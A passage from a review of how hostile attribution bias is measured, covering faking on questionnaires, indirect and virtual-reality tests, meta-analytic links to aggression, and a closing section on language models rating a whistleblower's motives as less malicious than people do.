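| Anna | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 50% |
| Ben | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 | 79% |
| Carla | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 50% |

Ben is about as good as Anna at telling hostile acts from accidents, while Carla has trouble with it. But on a test with only ambiguous stories, Ben would look biased, and Anna and Carla would look the same. Training in how to read people might help Carla, but a reason to give people the benefit of the doubt would help Ben more.

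Ben may also have good reasons for his criterion. If both kinds of error are equally bad and a share p of the acts a person meets are hostile, the criterion that gives the most right answers is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′.

Given Ben's sensitivity, a criterion of −0.82 is best if about four in five of the acts he meets are hostile. It is also best if only half are hostile and overlooking a hostile act harms him almost four times as much as suspecting a harmless one. Either could be true for someone who lives among violent people. The criterion therefore measures Ben's readiness to see hostility but doesn't show that this readiness is excessive.

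### What the analysis assumes

The calculation needs stories for which either "hostile" or "not hostile" is the correct answer, and some of the AIHQ's intentional vignettes don't meet this requirement. A respondent who sees someone jumping the grocery line as merely rude has understood the story, but the formula would count the answer as a failure to detect hostility. A researcher could use the AIHQ to measure how well people tell deliberate acts from accidents, but that is a different skill from detecting hostility.

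The theory also assumes that each story gives the respondent an impression of how hostile the act was, and that the respondent answers "hostile" whenever the impression is strong enough. These impressions are assumed to follow a bell curve for each kind of story, with the same spread for both. If impressions of the intentional stories vary more than those of the accidental ones, d′ will depend on the criterion, and Anna and Ben may not be equally good at telling the two kinds apart. Researchers can check whether the spreads are equal by collecting ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, because each point on the rating scale serves as a separate criterion.

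Each person should also apply the same criterion to every story. The factor analyses of the AIHQ make this doubtful, since people who readily see hostility in a friend's actions may be slower to see it in a stranger's. If the intentional stories were mostly about friends and the accidental ones mostly about strangers, such a person would seem more sensitive than they are. A careful test would use each relationship equally often in both kinds of story.

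Finally, the estimates need many more stories than the AIHQ has. With five of each kind, attentive respondents will often get every story right, and z is infinite for shares of 0% and 100%. A common fix is to add half an answer to each count and one story to each total, which turns five out of five into 5.5/6 and none out of five into 0.5/6. A perfect record then gives a sensitivity of 2.77, and misreading one accident as hostile lowers it to 2.06. For someone like Anna, the standard error of d′ would be about 0.9 with five stories of each kind. Getting it below 0.3 would take around 50 of each, and the stories would have to be hard enough that people sometimes got them wrong.

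## Socially desirable answers and indirect tests

People can easily make themselves look trusting on most tests of hostile attribution, because they can tell which answers look paranoid without any training in psychology. The AIHQ includes direct questions about whether someone acted on purpose, and the word-sentence task pairs words like "inconsiderate" with innocent sentences.

Some people have good reason to avoid hostile answers. A prisoner's release may depend partly on the assessment, and a child may expect an adult interviewer to disapprove of "I'd push him". People can also have a reason to exaggerate. A man who says he hit someone in self-defense benefits from appearing to see threats, and a child who says "he did it on purpose" may hope for sympathy.

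### Lying, self-flattery and poor insight

Suppose three prisoners read a story in which a stranger bumps into them. Ray is sure the bump was deliberate but writes "accident" because a psychologist will read his answer. This is impression management, which means deliberately distorting answers to impress others. Luis writes "accident" and means it. He thinks of himself as fair-minded, but in a crowded corridor he would assume the stranger was attacking him. Psychologists call this sincere self-flattery self-deception. Owen does not flatter himself, but he has never noticed that he often takes accidents for insults.

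A promise of anonymity might change Ray's answer but not the other two. Owen's poor insight is a problem mainly for trait inventories, because in a vignette he only has to say what he thinks of the stranger.

Some aggressive children flatter themselves or have poor insight into their own behavior. *Relations between the hostile attribution bias and the positive illusory bias* cites earlier research which found that aggressive children overestimate their social competence. *Virtual Triggers Real Reactions* (Westerveld, Asscher and Creemers, 2025) cites evidence that aggressive boys underestimate their own aggression.

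The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding has separate 20-item scales for impression management and self-deception. The impression management items are claims that few people could honestly make, such as "I always obey laws, even if I'm unlikely to get caught". The self-deception items are overconfident claims, such as "Once I've made up my mind, other people can seldom change my opinion".

### How much people distort their answers

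There is little direct evidence on socially desirable answers to measures of hostile attribution itself. In the most relevant study, 146 violent prisoners took the Hostile Interpretations Questionnaire before release. Simourd and Mamuza found significant faking in the prisoners' answers to questionnaires on anger and hostility. The faking was more closely tied to impression management than to self-deception, so they concluded that it was deliberate. They considered the Hostile Interpretations Questionnaire, which was their own, less affected than others. Its alpha of .86 doesn't count against faking, because a man who always picks the innocent answer is also consistent.

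Westerveld and her coauthors tested 84 boys and young men in two Dutch juvenile detention centers. Those who scored higher on a social desirability scale reported less hostile attribution (r = −.24) and much less reactive aggression, impulsive aggression in response to provocation (r = −.49). The hostile attribution scale had only four items, such as "no one can be trusted", so it measured general distrust more than how the boys interpreted particular events. It was also less reliable than the aggression scale, but the two correlations still differ clearly after adjusting for unreliability (−.31 against −.57). The boys may have been more willing to admit distrust than violence.

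Hildebrand, Wibbelink and Verschuere (2018), in *Do impression management and self-deception distort self-report measures*, found a similar pattern when they pooled 17 studies of offenders. Impression management correlated at −.12 with questionnaires about antisocial thinking and at −.32 with questionnaires about traits such as anger and impulsiveness. Across all the questionnaires, the average correlation was −.16 for impression management and −.12 for self-deception. The true correlation for impression management may be weaker, because studies that found no relation seem less likely to have been published. In three samples of violent offenders, including Simourd and Mamuza's, the average correlation for self-deception was only −.04.

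There is only weak evidence that people fake their answers more when more is at stake. As one would expect if they did, impression management correlated at −.35 with the questionnaires in the two studies where answers could affect something like parole, compared with −.16 in ten studies without such consequences. But the correlation was only −.06 in four studies where consequences were possible but unclear.

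A better test would be an experiment in which some people answered the same provocation stories anonymously and others under their own names. Researchers could also test whether children answer differently when alone with an examiner than when in a group. None of these studies made either comparison.

Correlations with a desirability scale also miss any faking that lowers everyone's score by the same amount. To measure this shift, researchers have to tell people to fake. Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson did this with jail detainees who had moderate or high levels of psychopathy. While faking, the detainees scored lower on average than college students and people in the community on three psychopathy questionnaires.

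Anguiano-Carrasco, Vigil-Colet and Ferrando (2013), in *Controlling social desirability may attenuate faking effects*, had 215 Spanish students fill in aggression questionnaires twice, six weeks apart, once answering honestly and once imagining they were applying for a job they really wanted. The table shows their average scores on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. The scores in the last two columns are statistically corrected for social desirability.

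| Aggression scale | Honest | Faked | Honest, corrected | Faked, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 44.5 | 41.6 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Verbal | 48.4 | 39.9 | 49.3 | 42.5 |
| Indirect (such as gossip) | 47.5 | 40.6 | 57.6 | 52.1 |

Faking lowered verbal aggression scores by 8.5 points but physical aggression scores by only 3.0, probably because most students admit to little violence even when they answer honestly. The students also differed widely in how much they changed their verbal and indirect scores, so faking altered their ranking as well as the averages. The researchers left out the hostility scale of the Buss-Perry questionnaire, so the study doesn't show how far people can hide suspicion.

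### The dispute over correcting scores

Some researchers discard respondents with high desirability scores, and others subtract the part of each score that desirability predicts. Anguiano-Carrasco and her coauthors cite a study in which such a correction changed the rank of 85% of job candidates, so the correction's accuracy matters a good deal.

Some people who say they obey every law really do. The psychologist Liad Uziel has argued that people with high impression management scores behave about as well as they say they do. If he is right, they may also honestly see less hostility in others, and correcting for those scores would remove part of what the test is meant to measure.

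Let X be the hostile attribution score, S the desirability score, and Y aggression as other people report it. After researchers remove from X everything that S predicts, its correlation with Y is

corrected r = (r_XY − r_XS × r_SY) / √(1 − r_XS²).

Suppose that r_XY is .30 and r_XS is −.35. If S measures only faking and is unrelated to real aggression, r_SY is 0, and the correction raises r_XY from .30 to .32. If S measures real agreeableness and correlates at −.35 with aggression, the correction lowers r_XY from .30 to .19. Correcting for S therefore risks a much larger error than the one it might fix.

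Hildebrand and colleagues describe a study of child molesters in which several corrections had almost no effect on how well questionnaires predicted reoffending. Results like this don't show that desirability scales measure personality and not faking, although some researchers take them as evidence of it. If r_XS is −.16, the average in the meta-analysis, removing pure faking would raise a correlation of .30 only to .304, a gain too small for any ordinary study to detect.

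Two other findings in their review are more informative. Violent prisoners with low impression management scores were at higher risk of offending according to a statistical risk assessment, not just their own account, which suggests the scale partly measures real differences between people. But in a study of 11,370 offenders, those with high scores reported attitudes that were less antisocial, yet were more likely to have committed crimes such as homicide and incest. These offenders had the most to gain from looking good. The scale probably measures both real differences and attempts to look good, and Hildebrand and colleagues advise against using it alone to discard or adjust anyone's answers.

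The Spanish study uses a more refined correction, which estimates how strongly each question is related to a few desirability items and removes only the part of the answers linked to desirability. With this correction, faking lowered physical aggression scores by 0.6 points instead of 3.0, but it still lowered verbal aggression scores by 6.8 points instead of 8.5 and indirect aggression scores by 5.6 instead of 6.9. The correction also raised the honest scores for physical and indirect aggression by 8 to 10 points, more than faking had lowered them. Either the correction went too far, or the students had not answered very honestly when asked to.

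### Tests that are harder to see through

Instead of correcting the answers, researchers can use a test whose purpose is less obvious, or record something that people can't easily control. Many such scores are differences, for example between response times to hostile and to harmless words. If two measures vary equally, have an average reliability of R, and correlate with each other at r, the reliability of their difference is

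(R − r) / (1 − r).

Fast people tend to be fast with every word, so the two response times might each have a reliability of .90 and correlate at .80. The difference between them would then have a reliability of only .50, because subtraction removes most of the stable variation between people and keeps the measurement error in both.

**Timed word-sentence judgments.** In *The impact of self-control on aggressive behavior*, respondents quickly rated how well a hostile and a benign interpretation fitted each of 16 ambiguous scenarios. The score was the hostile total minus the benign total, with an alpha of .79. Subtraction lowers reliability less here because ratings of hostile and benign interpretations don't rise and fall together as response times do. Answering quickly leaves respondents less time to reconsider, but they can still see which interpretation is hostile and give it a low rating.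 Response times are harder to fake, but according to *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, difference scores based on them are often unreliable in tests of attention to threat.

**Story completion.** A Dutch version of the Picture-Frustration Study has 12 cartoons of conflicts. In one, a customer tells a shopkeeper that his watch has stopped for the third time. Respondents write the shopkeeper's reply, and a rater scores it from 1 (not at all hostile) to 7 (extremely hostile). Among 231 violent patients, the alpha was .76, the test-retest correlation .67 and the correlation between raters .77. The AIHQ's hostility score was less consistent, with an alpha of .52 in patients with schizophrenia, mainly because it uses only five vignettes. With 12, its alpha would be about .72. The reply shows how rudely someone would answer, not whether they think the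 customer meant harm, and a hostile respondent can still write a polite one.

Van den Berg and Lansu (2020), in *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too*, played recorded comments to 881 Dutch adolescents, who imagined that a classmate was speaking to them. The words were positive, negative or ambiguous, and the tone was positive, negative or neutral. "Nice new shoes" in a nasty tone might be sarcasm, and "you are so special" could be taken in several ways. After each comment, the adolescents rated the speaker's intent from 1 (mean) to 7 (friendly).

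Each adolescent heard every combination of words and tone only once, so researchers can't calculate an alpha for any one combination. Recorded laughter can also test for hostile attribution if listeners say whether someone is laughing with them or at them. These tests are more lifelike than written stories, but their purpose is just as obvious.

A researcher can blend photographs of the same person looking happy and looking angry, and find the blend at which a participant's answers switch from "happy" to "angry". Showing many faces makes the estimate more precise. But participants can see anger in a face without thinking that the person means harm, and those who want to look trusting can answer "happy" more often.

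The study of attention and interpretation used a task that is harder to fake. Volunteers watched a rapid stream of images that included one or two faces, with each image shown for 70 milliseconds. People often miss the second of two faces that appear in quick succession. The score was how often volunteers noticed an angry face after a neutral one, minus how often they noticed a neutral face after an angry one.

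Each of these percentages comes from only 24 trials. If a person catches about half the faces, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The researchers excluded 12 of the 83 volunteers because of poor data on this task. The task measures how strongly angry faces attract attention, not how people interpret what someone did.

Electrodes on the scalp usually pick up a larger negative wave, called the N400, about 400 milliseconds after a reader sees a word that doesn't fit what they expected. A researcher can present stories in which the last word reveals whether an act was hostile or harmless. If a harmless ending produces a large N400, the reader was probably expecting hostility. People can't easily fake this response, although they can spoil the test by not paying attention.

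The signal is small compared with the brain's other electrical activity, so researchers average it over many stories. If single responses vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, and responses to harmless and hostile endings differ by about 2, then with n stories of each kind, the standard error of one person's difference is 10 × √(2/n). For 40 stories of each kind, that is 2.2 microvolts, which is larger than the difference. Reducing the standard error to 1 microvolt would take 200 stories of each kind. An average over many people can still be precise, so the method is better suited to comparing groups than to testing individuals.

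### Asking in the moment, or asking somebody else

Researchers can also encourage honest answers without hiding the purpose of the test. Westerveld's team put the detained boys in a virtual schoolyard, where research assistants controlled the other characters. After each scene, the boys rated from 1 to 10 how much the other person had been trying to bother them.

These ratings had no significant correlation with social desirability, but they were also unrelated to the boys' answers on the distrust questionnaire. Each scene had only one rating, so the lack of correlation could reflect measurement error as much as candor. The scenes also differed in how ambiguous they were. The average rating was 2.6 when another boy came up, coughed and made small talk, and 8.5 when a boy ordered the respondents to leave, which left little doubt that he was hostile.

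Nelson, Cramer and colleagues (2018), in *Children's hostile intent attributions and emotional distress*, gave provocation stories to fourth-graders in 222 families and asked both parents to answer as they thought their child would. Adding the parents' answers to the children's own seemed to improve predictions of aggression, as reported by classmates. The children may have hidden some of their suspicion, or parents who knew their child got into fights may have assumed that the child saw hostility everywhere.

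### Candor against consistency

By a rough calculation, an indirect test that nobody can fake would need a reliability of about .74 to correlate with aggression as strongly as a direct questionnaire does. The calculation assumes that the questionnaire has a reliability of .86 and correlates with impression management at −.35, as in the two studies with real consequences, and that all of that correlation comes from faking. Faking then accounts for about 12% of the variance in questionnaire scores, which leaves 74% that reflects hostile attribution. A true correlation of .30 with aggression would appear as .30 × √.74, or .26, on the questionnaire. On an indirect test with a reliability of .50, it would appear as .30 × √.50, or .21.

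Desirability scales miss some faking, so the questionnaire may do worse than this. Still, when the answers have no consequences for the respondent, a direct test with a credible promise of confidentiality is probably the better choice. A parole board has no good option, because a prisoner can fake the questionnaire, and if the indirect test has a reliability of .50, the typical error in his score is 0.7 standard deviations.

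## Whether scores predict aggressive behavior

Children who see more hostility in ambiguous provocations are, on average, slightly more aggressive than other children. The link is much stronger in some studies than in others, and researchers still don't know why. There is less evidence about adults, and much of it only compares one questionnaire with another.

### The average link in children

In their 2019 meta-analysis, Verhoef and colleagues combined 219 effect sizes from 111 studies of 29,272 children. The average effect was d = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39), or a correlation of about .16, and 186 of the 219 effects were in the expected direction.

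However, the average effect describes individual studies poorly. Chance differences between samples account for only about 24% of the variance in the results, while differences between studies account for 69%. By a rough calculation, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a new study's true effect could easily fall anywhere between −0.15 and 0.8. A psychologist who starts using one of these tests can't assume that it predicts aggressive behavior as well as the average test does.

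The meta-analysis covers only studies that measured hostile attribution and aggression at the same time, so it can't show whether hostile attribution predicts later aggression or which came first. A boy who often hits people will often get hit back, and may learn to expect it. Perrone and colleagues did follow children over time, and found that the Brazilian four-year-olds who called the bear mean were no more aggressive at six or seven than the others. But that was a weak test, since it used a single story and most of the children gave the hostile answer.

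Orobio de Castro and colleagues found an almost identical average, d = 0.35, in 2002. The 2019 meta-analysis includes nearly all of their studies, but two-thirds of its studies are new, so the estimate has held up well. In both analyses, the link was stronger in more aggressive samples and among aggressive children whose classmates also rejected them (0.61 in 2019, compared with 0.30 for samples chosen only for aggression). The 2002 analysis also found a stronger link in children aged 8 to 12, but the 2019 analysis did not.

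Neither analysis found that the answer format mattered. If Milich and Dodge were right that a forced choice removes the bias, studies with closed questions should have found smaller effects than studies with open ones. The lack of such a finding counts against their idea, though not decisively, because the studies differed in many other ways.

The stronger link in more aggressive samples may come partly from how researchers choose the children. The average effect (d) was 0.27 in ordinary samples, 0.39 in studies that selected extremely aggressive children who were not in treatment, and 0.48 in studies of children referred to clinics. A d of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about .13. With the same correlation, comparing only the most and least aggressive quarters of children would produce a d of about 0.34, because leaving out the middle half exaggerates the difference.

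Publication bias, researchers' tendency to leave disappointing results unpublished, probably doesn't explain the average effect. Effects from unpublished data were larger than published ones (0.40 against 0.31), although that difference could be due to chance.

Unreliable tests lower the correlation between scores and aggressive behavior, but not enough to make a strong correlation look weak. Researchers reported an alpha for only 97 of the 219 effects. These alphas averaged .73, and tests with higher alphas tended to show larger effects. Correcting a correlation of .16 for an alpha of .73 raises it only to about .19.

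### Stories, videos and real children

The largest differences in the meta-analysis were between ways of presenting the provocation:

| How the child encountered the provocation | Studies | Children | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a story | 17 | 6,363 | 0.44 |
| Heard a story | 42 | 10,152 | 0.36 |
| Heard a story with pictures | 14 | 2,756 | 0.27 |
| Saw pictures only | 6 | 1,340 | 0.25 |
| Watched a video | 19 | 3,674 | 0.23 |
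| Watched dolls or played with them | 1 | 98 | 0.27 |
| Played a computer game against a supposed child | 1 | 75 | 0.36 |
| Dealt with a real child | 2 | 57 | 1.33 |

Verhoef and colleagues attribute the last figure to emotional involvement. They propose that a calm child can consider several explanations for a provocation, while an angry child falls back on expectations formed by past experience. A test that upsets children should therefore reveal more of the hostile expectations that drive their aggression.

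This fits the result for real children but not the rest of the table. Among imaginary provocations, videos had the lowest figure and stories that children read for themselves had the highest, even though a video of a child ruining your drawing should be more involving than a paragraph about it. The difference was larger than chance would usually produce. The computer game, in which children raced cars against what they thought was another child, did no better than a recorded story. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that the children may have accepted the other player's behavior as part of the game. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

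Viewers of a video have to remember that they are supposed to be the victim on the screen, which is harder than imagining it when a story says "you". The aggressive boys in Dodge and Frame's study were more suspicious than other boys only when they were the victims themselves, so a child who watches the video as a bystander may show little bias.

Some of the differences also come from which children got which test. Among ordinary children, the effect was nearly the same for recorded stories (0.24) and videos (0.20). When Verhoef and colleagues tried to separate the influences of presentation, severity and other features, they could use only 74 of the 219 effects, because most studies lacked some of the information. Some combinations, such as clinic patients facing a real child, did not occur. The influences overlapped too much to separate, and a model that included none of them fitted best.

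The figure of 1.33 is also very uncertain. If the 57 children had been in a single study with two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.75 to 1.9. Both studies selected extremely aggressive children, which tends to raise d. Small studies also tend to exaggerate differences. With 14 children in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.78 to be statistically significant, so any significant difference in a study of this size will be large.

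Even so, the true effect may well be larger than for stories. More studies would settle this, but they are hard to do. Verhoef, van Dijk and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Interactive virtual reality assessment of aggressive social information processing in boys*. A staged conflict between children can turn into a real one, and a child actor can't behave identically with every participant. Differences in the actor's behavior could also inflate the link between hostile attribution and aggression. If an actor is a little colder toward an aggressive boy who has just been rude to him, the boy will be right to see more hostility.

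### The same provocation in virtual reality and as a story

To get around these problems, the same group built a virtual classroom. A boy puts on a headset, walks around a four-by-four-meter area, and uses controllers as his hands. He builds a tower of blocks or throws balls at cans, and he can talk to the other boys in the classroom, hit them, or knock over their towers. The experimenters tell him that these are real children from other schools who have logged on at the same time. In fact, an experimenter controls them, using fixed movements and lines that young actors recorded.

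In a pilot study with 32 boys, attributions in virtual reality correlated moderately to strongly with attributions in ordinary stories. In *Interactive Virtual Reality versus Vignette-Based Assessment of Children’s Aggressive Social Information Processing*, Verhoef, Verhulp and colleagues (2021) then ran a much better test with 184 Dutch boys aged 7 to 13. Of these, 118 attended special schools for children with behavior problems, where their teachers had identified them as often aggressive.

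Each boy took both tests, about a week apart. The recorded stories described the same events as the virtual scenes, except that a boy who built towers in one test threw balls in the other. In one provocation, another boy ruined the participant's game, and in the other, two boys refused to let him join in. The boys rated from 1 to 10 how much the other boy had tried to be mean and how much he had tried to hinder them, and the average of these ratings was the hostile attribution score. They also rated their anger and explained what they had wanted to achieve. An assistant recorded what the boys did in virtual reality, and after the stories the boys said what they would do. Their teachers rated how aggressive they were at school.

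These are the correlations with the teachers' ratings:

| Measure | Ruined game, virtual reality | Ruined game, story | Refused entry, virtual reality | Refused entry, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | .20 | .15 | .12 | .06 |
| Hostile attribution | .29 | .07 | .05 | −.05 |
| Wanting revenge | .27 | .14 | .34 | .17 |
| Aggressive response | .32 | .20 | .35 | .23 |

With this many boys, correlations up to about .15 could easily be due to chance. When a boy ruined the game, hostile attribution was related to aggression at school in virtual reality (.29) but not in the story (.07). The difference between these two correlations is also larger than chance would usually produce (p is about .02), though it is one of many comparisons in the study.

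The boys' attribution scores for the ruined game in the story and in virtual reality correlated at only .12. Their scores for the two stories correlated at .27 or more, even though the stories described different events. Hearing both stories on the same day may partly explain the higher correlation.

For the refusals, by contrast, the two attribution scores correlated at .40, but neither was related to aggression. Scores from two methods can therefore correlate with each other without predicting which boys are more aggressive. Perhaps aggressive boys find a refusal about as unkind as other boys do, but differ in wanting to get even.

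The result for revenge, however, is less impressive than it looks, because in virtual reality the experimenter asked about a boy's goal by reminding him of what he had just done and asking why. A boy who had just knocked over a tower could say little except that he was angry or wanted to retaliate. Revenge goals and aggressive responses correlated at .80 for the refusal and .86 for the ruined game, so the two rows of the table come close to measuring the same thing.

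The boys judged the other boy's intent only after they had responded to him, so some may have called him mean to justify hitting him. This would produce a correlation between hostile attribution and aggression even if seeing hostility had not caused them to hit him.

Verhoef and colleagues also tested how much of the variance in teacher-rated aggression each method explained beyond the other. Anger, attribution and revenge in the stories together explained 5% of the variance when the story was about the refusal and 4% when it was about the ruined game. Adding the same three measures from virtual reality explained another 12% and 9%. When the virtual reality measures were entered first, the stories added only 3% and 2%, which could be due to chance.

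What the boys said they would do in the stories still explained 3% and 2% of the variance in aggression beyond what they did in virtual reality, and these small gains were statistically significant. In two further scenes, the boys had a chance to steal from another boy or to win by sabotaging his game. Here the two methods correlated about equally with aggression at school, at .20 each for stealing and, for sabotage, .32 (story) and .29 (virtual reality). Adding virtual reality to the stories explained another 2% of the variance in aggression for stealing and 5% for sabotage, less than the 7% to 12% it added for the provocations.

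That difference fits the idea of emotional involvement, since a provocation should upset a boy more than a chance to win points would. The boys said they cared more about what happened in virtual reality, with average engagement of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for the stories. But they weren't angrier in virtual reality, where their anger after the ruined game averaged 6.8, compared with the 7.5 they predicted for the story. They did, however, underestimate their aggression. When other boys refused to let them join in, 38% responded aggressively in virtual reality, but only 14% said they would in the story. For the ruined game, the figures were 58% and 42%.

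Stronger anger therefore doesn't seem to explain why virtual reality works better, at least if we trust the boys' ratings. A simpler explanation is that people are bad at imagining how they would react. In virtual reality, boys only had to report what they had just felt and thought.

All these correlations would probably be smaller in an ordinary school, because nearly two-thirds of the boys came from schools for children with behavior problems. The virtual scenes may also have been less ambiguous than intended. A boy who had chatted happily with the other boy beforehand had a reason to think the damage was an accident, and Verhoef and colleagues acknowledge that such interactions make ambiguity harder to control than in a story.

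### Adults

The SCOPE project, in which Pinkham's team compared tests for schizophrenia trials, did not recommend the AIHQ for its next phase. Buck and colleagues (2016) explain that this was mainly because AIHQ scores were not related to how well patients functioned in everyday tasks, work and communication with other people. The three tests recommended in the project's final report, *Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation (SCOPE)* (2021), all measure skills, such as recognizing emotions or understanding hints, and have right answers.

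Buck and his coauthors, who include one of the AIHQ's creators, reply that this was the wrong criterion. Someone who thinks his neighbors want to harm him may still cook, pay bills and keep a job, but he will probably get into arguments. They reanalyzed data from 220 patients using outcomes more closely related to conflict. For some of these outcomes, clinicians, relatives or close friends rated how often a patient argued, fought or destroyed property.

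Patients with higher blame scores also scored higher on self-report questionnaires of paranoia and hostility, and they had more conflict with other people. Their hostility symptoms tended to get worse over the following two to four weeks. These links were small to moderate, and the links with paranoia, hostility and conflict remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' symptoms.

The reply is reasonable, since nobody had a good theory of why suspicion should make people worse at rescheduling an appointment. But choosing new outcomes after a test has failed to predict the original ones gives it more chances to succeed. Two of the new questionnaires, on aggressive acts and on hostility as a personality trait, had only 47 respondents. The conflict scale that relatives and others filled in includes crying, clinging and self-harm, so a bad score doesn't always mean a patient was aggressive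 toward anyone.

Results among adults without psychosis are mixed, and Kastner describes earlier findings in adults as inconsistent. In *Hostile attribution bias in impulsive and premeditated aggression*, Helfritz-Sinville and Stanford gave vignettes to people whose aggression was impulsive, people whose aggression was planned, and people who were not aggressive. They expected the impulsive group to see more hostility, but that group didn't describe the ambiguous acts as hostile. Both aggressive groups described more hostile reactions, which Helfritz-Sinville and Stanford take as indirect evidence of a bias. That inference assumes what the study was supposed to test. People can react aggressively to an accident because they have a bad temper or think aggression works.

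*The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* compared questionnaires with behavior in a laboratory. Volunteers rated how well hostile words fitted ambiguous sentences and filled in questionnaires on aggression and antisocial behavior. Then 53 of them played a reaction game against a supposed opponent. Before each round, they chose the volume and length of an unpleasant noise that the opponent would hear if he lost. Their average choice was their aggression score. The opponent's choices became harsher over the 24 rounds.

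People who gave higher hostile ratings reported more aggression on the questionnaires, but they didn't generally choose louder or longer noises. Noise choices were related to how strongly angry faces caught a person's attention. People who scored high on both hostile ratings and attention to angry faces were the most aggressive in the most provoking rounds.

The small sample weakens this evidence against hostile attribution. With 53 people, a correlation has to reach about .27 to be significant, which is larger than the research on children suggests. The provocation was also not very ambiguous. After choosing a noise, players saw the volume and duration their opponent had chosen for them, and a long blast near the maximum is clearly deliberate. A tendency to see hostility in unclear acts can have little effect on behavior when the hostility is obvious.

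### When both scores come from questionnaires

Hostile ratings may also have correlated with questionnaire scores because people answered both with the same habits, such as circling high numbers or trying to look good.

Suppose a share t of the variance in each score reflects what the questionnaire is meant to measure, a share h reflects a common habit of answering, and the rest is random error. If the habit is unrelated to real hostile attribution and real aggression, then

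observed r = √(t₁ × t₂) × true r + √(h₁ × h₂).

If t = .60 and h = .15 for both questionnaires, a true correlation of .20 produces an observed correlation of .60 × .20 + .15 = .27. If teachers or relatives rated aggression just as accurately but did not share the habit, the observed correlation would be .12. If hostile attribution were unrelated to aggression, the two questionnaires would still correlate at .15, which is statistically significant in a sample of 200 people.

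In Westerveld's study of detained Dutch boys, social desirability scores correlated at −.24 with distrust and −.49 with reactive aggression. The wish to look good could therefore by itself produce a correlation of .12 (the product of the two) between distrust and reactive aggression. The true inflation may be smaller, because some boys who say they behave well really do.

Overlapping content adds to the problem, since the noise study used the full Buss-Perry questionnaire, with its statements about suspicion.

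Agreement can be much weaker when the methods differ. SCOPE patients rated how much they would trust each of 42 strangers shown in photographs, and these ratings had a correlation of only .03 with how readily the patients blamed people in the AIHQ. Buck and colleagues conclude that these are two separate biases. That may be right, but the result also shows that two tests of "suspicion" may have little in common when their questions differ in content and form.

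### When the criterion is a single act

Researchers can avoid questionnaires by recording what people do, but a single act is a poor measure of how aggressive someone is. Whether a man shouts at a driver depends on how he slept, whether he is late, and what the driver did. Unreliable measures of aggression make correlations with test scores smaller, just as unreliable tests do.

Hostile attribution scores should correlate more strongly with aggression averaged over many occasions than with aggression on one occasion. For example, if the true correlation between hostile attribution and aggression is .30, the test's reliability is .70, and aggression on any two occasions correlates at .15, test scores will correlate at only about .10 with behavior on one occasion. Averaging behavior over 20 occasions raises its reliability from .15 to .78 and the expected correlation to .22. A teacher's rating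 has a similar advantage because it summarizes weeks of behavior.

Another problem with official records is that serious violence is rare. If 5% of patients assault somebody during a study, the other 95% are recorded as equally peaceful, although some of them came close. At that rate, if an underlying tendency to violence correlates at .30 with a test score, the score's correlation with a yes-or-no record of assault is only about .14. The link between hostile attribution and violent episodes that Buck and colleagues cite from an earlier study could therefore be more important than a small correlation would suggest.

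This argument has a limit, because an unreliable measure of aggression weakens its correlation with every predictor in the same proportion. The virtual classroom study compared all the boys' answers about the same stories with their teachers' ratings of aggression. What the boys said they would do correlated at .20 and .23 with those ratings, while their judgments of intent correlated at .07 and −.05. The teachers may have misjudged some boys, but that can't explain the difference between the two kinds of answer.

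## What language models answer when asked about motives

Researchers have used language models to score people's answers to the AIHQ, but apparently nobody has published a study in which a model takes the AIHQ or responds to one of the standard sets of children's stories. Models have taken broader tests. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of human tests for models, includes the Buss-Perry questionnaire, which has a hostility scale. A model has no friends or strangers to be suspicious of, so its answers to the statements on that scale are hard to interpret. But it can explain what somebody did in a story, and researchers have recently begun to study these explanations.

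### How models rate a whistleblower

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) is the study closest to a test of hostile attribution. The respondent imagines being a physician whose colleague, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for services that never took place. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The respondent then rates 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 to 6. There are three statements each about duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm, such as wanting to humiliate others.

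The human ratings came from earlier research with 867 people. Wu and Shi gave the same statements to Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model that anyone can download and inspect. For each version of the story, they used 200 invented respondents, each with an age, gender and student status.

Gemma rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, depending on what Dr Bauer had done. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma also rated self-interest about a point lower than people did and concern for others about a point higher. But its ratings weren't always more favorable. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, it also rated duty and concern for others lower than people did. Both Gemma and the human respondents rated the wish to harm as most likely when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper.

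Four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also attributed less malice than people did to Dr Bauer when the fraud was reported by Dr Bauer, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, found the same pattern in five models, with gaps of 0.69 to 2.35 points. Those five models ranked Dr Bauer's moral character across the conditions in the same order as people did, so a researcher who asked only for moral judgments would have missed the difference.

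The respondent to this story judges a third party and has not been harmed. The aggressive boys in Dodge and Frame's study showed their bias only when they were the victims, so a model's charitable view of Dr Bauer is weak evidence of how it would explain harm to itself. Dr Bauer also clearly acted deliberately, so only the motive is left to judge. Because the story doesn't reveal that motive, we can conclude that the models attributed less malice than people did, but not that they attributed too little.

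### Explanations in their own words

A rating scale that asks about malice suggests it to the respondent. In another part of the human research, 201 people instead explained a character's motives in their own words. They read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either keeps quiet or reports it. Depending on what Stephan did, 8.5 to 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story, and 0 to 1% of the completions mentioned such a wish.

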